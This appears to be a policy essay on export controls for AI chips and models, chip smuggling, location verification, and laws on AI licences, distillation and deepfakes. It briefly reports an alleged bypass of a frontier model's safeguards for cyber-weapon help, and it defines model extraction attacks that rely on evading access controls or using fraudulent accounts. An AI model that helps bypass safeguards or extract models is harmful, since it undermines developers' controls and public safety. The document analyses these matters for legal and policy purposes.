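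The new rule requires a licence for exports to five countries because of the risk of diversion: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company could stock its own data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence. It would still need a licence to provide more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

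The Malaysian owner is in the hardest position. It may have bought the chips for a local bank, lost that customer, and found that the only company willing to rent so many was Chinese. It never promised Nvidia to avoid Chinese customers, but it now needs the US government's permission. US police can't search its offices on their own authority, and Malaysia may not want to help them. But BIS can put the company on the Entity List, which would cut it off from the next generation of chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls.

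BIS will find it harder to identify the real customer. A developer could rent chips through a newly formed company in Singapore with local directors. The rule covers indirect access, and suppliers are expected to investigate ownership, but even an honest supplier can be deceived, and less honest suppliers may choose not to investigate thoroughly.

### Smuggled chips

The new rule does not directly address chips that smugglers have already taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain because the researchers worked from news reports and other public evidence about individual deals and had to judge how much smuggling that evidence missed.

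The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened the rules on the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. Machines with eight B200 chips were selling for close to half a million dollars each. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips. That many every three months would be about 65,000 a year, which is well within the think tank's range. But the newspaper's figure was a minimum and covered several chip models, so this is only a rough check.

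Nvidia has questioned whether smuggling on this scale makes sense, since the company provides no support or repairs for diverted products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, a statement that later prosecutions make hard to defend.

| Case | Goods and value | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | Servers worth $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips | Fraud charges, February 2025 |
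| Cadence, a US design-software company | About $45 million of chip-design tools and technology for a Chinese military university | Guilty plea and penalties of over $140 million, July 2025 |
| Geng and Yang, California | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Arrests, August 2025 |
| Hsu and his company, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
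| Ho and three others, Florida | 400 A100s exported, further shipments stopped, and $3.9 million in payments from China | Charges, November 2025 |
| Liaw and two others, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million worth diverted to China in a few weeks | Charges, March 2026 |

The values are not directly comparable, because some cover completed exports and others cover a whole business relationship. Cadence, which paid penalties, has assets and a reputation in the United States, so it is easier to punish than a broker who can close one company and open another.

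In the Texas case, prosecutors also charged a man whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The defendants in the New York case include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors while the real ones went to China. These are allegations, and the outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

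Dummy servers are a sensible tactic against an agency with so few inspectors. In 2025 BIS had only one export control officer responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia. One person can't regularly count the chips in every data centre in those regions, let alone check what they are used for. Congress raised the agency's budget for 2026 by 23 percent, to $235 million, but the servers in the New York case alone were worth more than ten times that amount.

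### Checking where a chip is

A chip could report its own location to make up for the shortage of inspectors. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and its signals are easy to fake. A more promising method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message.

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the signed number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

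Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correct answer from the chip after a hundredth of a second. The signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer to Singapore, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs some time to reply. Servers in other places would narrow the area further.

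A smuggler in Shanghai could delay a chip's response, which would make the chip look farther away, but can't make the response arrive sooner. The main technical risk is that someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond for a chip in China. A slow response proves little, since the network may be busy. A chip that never responds may have been discarded, or it could be in Shanghai or in a secure offline laboratory in Texas.

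The method would have worked well against the dummy servers, because an empty box has no key. It wouldn't help with the thousand chips in Johor, which are where their owner says they are. BIS needs to know who is using a chip to enforce the November rule, and a location check can't establish that.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could verify the location of its chips, partly by timing their communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it. The software also monitors temperature, power use and other signs of a chip's condition, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. Large cloud companies may well want the software to help maintain their machines, but a smuggler will not install it unless a licence or a law makes it compulsory.

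Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. It would require location verification on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

The main objection is that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no "backdoors" or "kill switches", and argued that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That argument is weaker against location checks than against shutdown controls, because a chip can send a signed reply to a timing message without a remote off switch or access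 to the customer's data. The commercial worry is more serious, since a buyer in Jakarta or São Paulo may reasonably fear that Congress will ask for location checks this year and something more intrusive later.

### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

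BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Officials worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the model could help produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the government for relying on verbal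 evidence without reporting an expert evaluation.

The order's legal basis depends on what a user of a hosted model receives. Model weights fit the export rules fairly well, since anyone who has them has the technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Some answers, such as detailed instructions for building a restricted device, might count as controlled technology, but a shortened email is unlikely to.

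The order could have rested on the theory that access to the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. It has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

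The government could reply that distillation lets a rival extract much of a model's ability from its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. The essay compares this with compiled software, from which an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The EAR still doesn't treat showing a foreigner the compiled program in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive on the wording of the rules, but distillation may be much easier than the reconstruction BIS had in mind when it wrote them.

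The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, but the outcome is unconfirmed. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode turned a voluntary arrangement for government review of new models into a form of licensing. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the government had still not published that arrangement in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

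In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law probably doesn't cover such use. The November rule on data centres doesn't fill that gap for models. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's category for model weights.

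The June order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would have come too late for copies already downloaded, and the EAR generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate for the largest models, which need many of them to run, but not for small models that can run on a laptop.

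## Laws that back or replace private terms for models

Export law does little to control a small model that already runs on someone's laptop, but lawmakers can still regulate what people do with it. Some statutes give legal force to a private term by requiring developers to put it in their licences or by penalising people who break it. Others forbid the harmful use itself, whatever the licence says and whether or not the user accepted it.

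### California's disclosure rule

The California AI Transparency Act works partly through licences. It covers publicly accessible services that create or alter images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It does not cover text. Developers of the covered services must embed hidden data in the output, called a "latent disclosure", that identifies it as the work of their AI system. They must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool.

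The statutory text, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, requires a developer that licenses its system to bind the licensee by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosures. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

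Lawmakers postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks it faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. Revoking one licence thirty days late could cost $150,000. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can also seek a court order against a licensee that keeps using the system after its licence is revoked. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has enforced the Act yet.

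### Revoking a licence to a downloaded file

Suppose a California studio downloads an open-weight image model and deletes the code that adds the hidden data to its images. Once the developer finds out, it has 96 hours to revoke the studio's licence. It can do this by email, but the studio's copy will keep working.

The email still changes the studio's legal position, because the statute itself requires a licensee to stop using the model after revocation. An ordinary revocation would achieve little if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley, who expect no legal enforcement of the contract term, call the mandate a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply. That seems slightly too pessimistic about a business in California, because a city attorney can sue the studio without proving that the developer lost money or owned anything.

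The rule has other, larger gaps. A developer must act on breaches it knows about, but the licensing provision doesn't require it to look for them, and it may prefer not to look. If the studio passes its altered copy to a friend who never accepted a licence, the friend may not be a "licensee" with a duty to stop. The feature can also be very easy to remove. In the first public release of Stable Diffusion, a few lines of the accompanying program added an invisible watermark, and users could delete those lines.

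The law that postponed the Act partly addresses this. From January 2027, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. This rule could matter more than revocation, because a site such as Hugging Face can remove a file for everyone who hasn't downloaded it.

### Exclusions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives developers a reason to exclude certain uses in their terms, even though they may never enforce those exclusions. It puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and have the system assessed. The provider is normally the company that developed the system, but under Article 25 anyone who repurposes an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider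 instead.

If a recruitment agency in Berlin adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the agency becomes the provider. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the agency information, technical access and other help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency has to meet the requirements without the help, and the developer benefits from its prohibition without suing or even knowing that the agency exists.

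The paragraph is awkwardly drafted. Read literally, an exclusion makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that relieves the original developer of the provider's role. But the only consequence the paragraph mentions is that the developer need not hand over documentation, so an exclusion more likely removes only that duty. Courts may not settle the point soon, because the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk duties beyond their original date of August 2026.

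Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under guidelines published that July, the European Commission will treat a company as a model's provider if the company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU even though the model's developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there. The company would then have to document the training of a model it didn't train, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

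Meta's European clause for Llama 4 may not be clear enough to have this effect. Meta's policy lets Europeans use products that contain the models, so it allows an American company to sell such a product in Paris. That is hard to reconcile with excluding the whole EU market.

The guidelines also give developers a reason to leave some restrictions out of their licences. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, change and share it without significant restrictions.

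| Term in the licence | Can the model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Non-commercial use only | No |
| Very large companies need a separate licence | No |
| No use in specified areas that seriously endanger safety or basic rights | Yes, if the ban is reasonable and proportionate |

A licence with Llama's threshold of 700 million users would not qualify, nor would one with the revenue limits that Mistral and Moonshot have used. A carefully drafted responsible-use licence is more likely to qualify, although a long or vague list of forbidden uses might disqualify it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

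### Sanctions for breaking terms of service

A bill before the US Congress would add government sanctions to private bans on distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

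The version introduced in the House, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is aimed at "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. These are unauthorised attempts to extract a model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. An attempt counts if it involves any of the following:

- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
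- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs

A foreign company that used only one account, registered honestly in its own name, could count as an attacker under the last of these. The definition requires a breach of the terms, but the terms need not be enforceable in court. The developer doesn't need a copyright either, since contractual rights to restrict access are enough. Breaching OpenAI's ban on training competing models could therefore lead to sanctions even if a judge in New York would hold that copyright law preempts the ban.

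Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers, and officials would have to decide whether to put new offenders on the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American chips. The president could also block their property in the United States. The bill covers only foreign persons, so it wouldn't affect an American start-up that trained its coding assistant on a rival's answers. But it isn't limited to Chinese ones, and a French company could become an "entity of concern" just by carrying out an extraction attack.

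Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to this use of private contracts, because terms of service vary between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little security risk. Maldonado would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which used thousands of false accounts, but not the French company with its single honest account. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, because much of that evidence would probably come from AI developers.

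Other critics question the bill's premise or its likely effect. The Institute for Law & AI observes that people often assume distillation is theft. The Center for Data Innovation warns that state-backed laboratories may accept sanctions rather than change their behavior.

Two narrower bills address distillation without punishing breaches of contract. One from July 2026 would let AI companies share information about distillation and other threats without breaking antitrust law if they notify the Justice Department before acting together, according to Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The other, from October, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation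 attacks* that the agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the sanctions bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes. The government could put a laboratory on the Entity List without a new law, but it had not done so over distillation as of October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

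### Fake nude images

San Francisco has acted against harmful uses of open-weight models without relying on a licence. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 websites that made fake nude images of real people. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Henderson and Lemley note that, according to the complaint, the operators modified open models. No developer had enforced its licence against such sites.

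According to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, Chiu relied on laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers sue a business for practices that break other laws. Chiu didn't have to show which model a site used or what its operator had agreed to.

The case looked difficult because only one defendant was in the United States, according to the Daily Journal's *SF City Attorney files lawsuit against deepfake nude image generators* (2024). KQED reported that Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, expected the generators' owners to argue that breaking the law in San Francisco could not require them to shut down worldwide.

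The city got further than that argument suggests, partly because some domain registrars helped. By 2 June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against running such sites. By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 of these services, according to Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026). Some of the blocked sites may still be accessible elsewhere, and operators can set up new ones cheaply.

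Legislators have passed more specific bans. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't forbid making an image privately or supplying the software. A California law signed that October extends civil liability to businesses that knowingly help deepfake pornography sites operate.

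Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to add AI systems that make such images to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, though the ban's current status is unconfirmed.

These laws apply both to a model's first user and to somebody who copied it from a stranger. They also have limits, particularly in the United States, where legal experts warned that the San Francisco litigation could prompt free-speech challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

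### Companies or legislatures

Henderson and Lemley recommend that lawmakers, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them by statute. They would also let courts develop tort law for harms such as fake sexual images. They don't want lawmakers to ban open models. They accept that regulation can also be unreasonable, but it at least goes through a political process, whereas a company alone writes its terms and decides whether to enforce them. A company will probably enforce a ban on competitors long before it enforces one on disinformation.

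They also think unenforced terms do harm. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbade users to bypass the model's safety measures and made no exception for researchers, which could discourage them from testing whether those measures work. If most developers adopted blanket bans on medical diagnosis, people could also miss out on useful tools.

Officials may also rely on the terms too much. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited its acceptable use policy. The agency's report then raised the possibility of government approval for model licences before release. If the licences are mostly unenforceable, approving them would provide little protection.

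Legislation is slower than a change to a developer's policy, which can take an afternoon. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came almost three years after Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But a quick policy change achieves little if the developer then does nothing about breaches, and Chiu was able to sue before the federal ban existed by using California's general law on business practices.

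Statutes are hard to enforce against offenders abroad, as the San Francisco case showed, but private terms are no easier to enforce. Meta could do little about Chinese military researchers who had already downloaded Llama. A government can at least pressure the domain registrars and hosting companies that a foreign site depends on.

The best argument for private terms is that they can cover lawful but risky uses. Henderson and Lemley concede that the First Amendment may prevent US lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation, while a company can refuse to let its model produce them. They add that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect the most serious sexual abuses, so statutes can deal with those.

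Military use poses a different problem because the government that would write the law is also the customer. In its 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Maldonado, the Defense Department tells officials to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Congress could forbid autonomous weapons, and such a law would bind the department more firmly than Anthropic's contract did. Until it does, a developer that objects to these weapons has to rely on its contract or refuse the sale.
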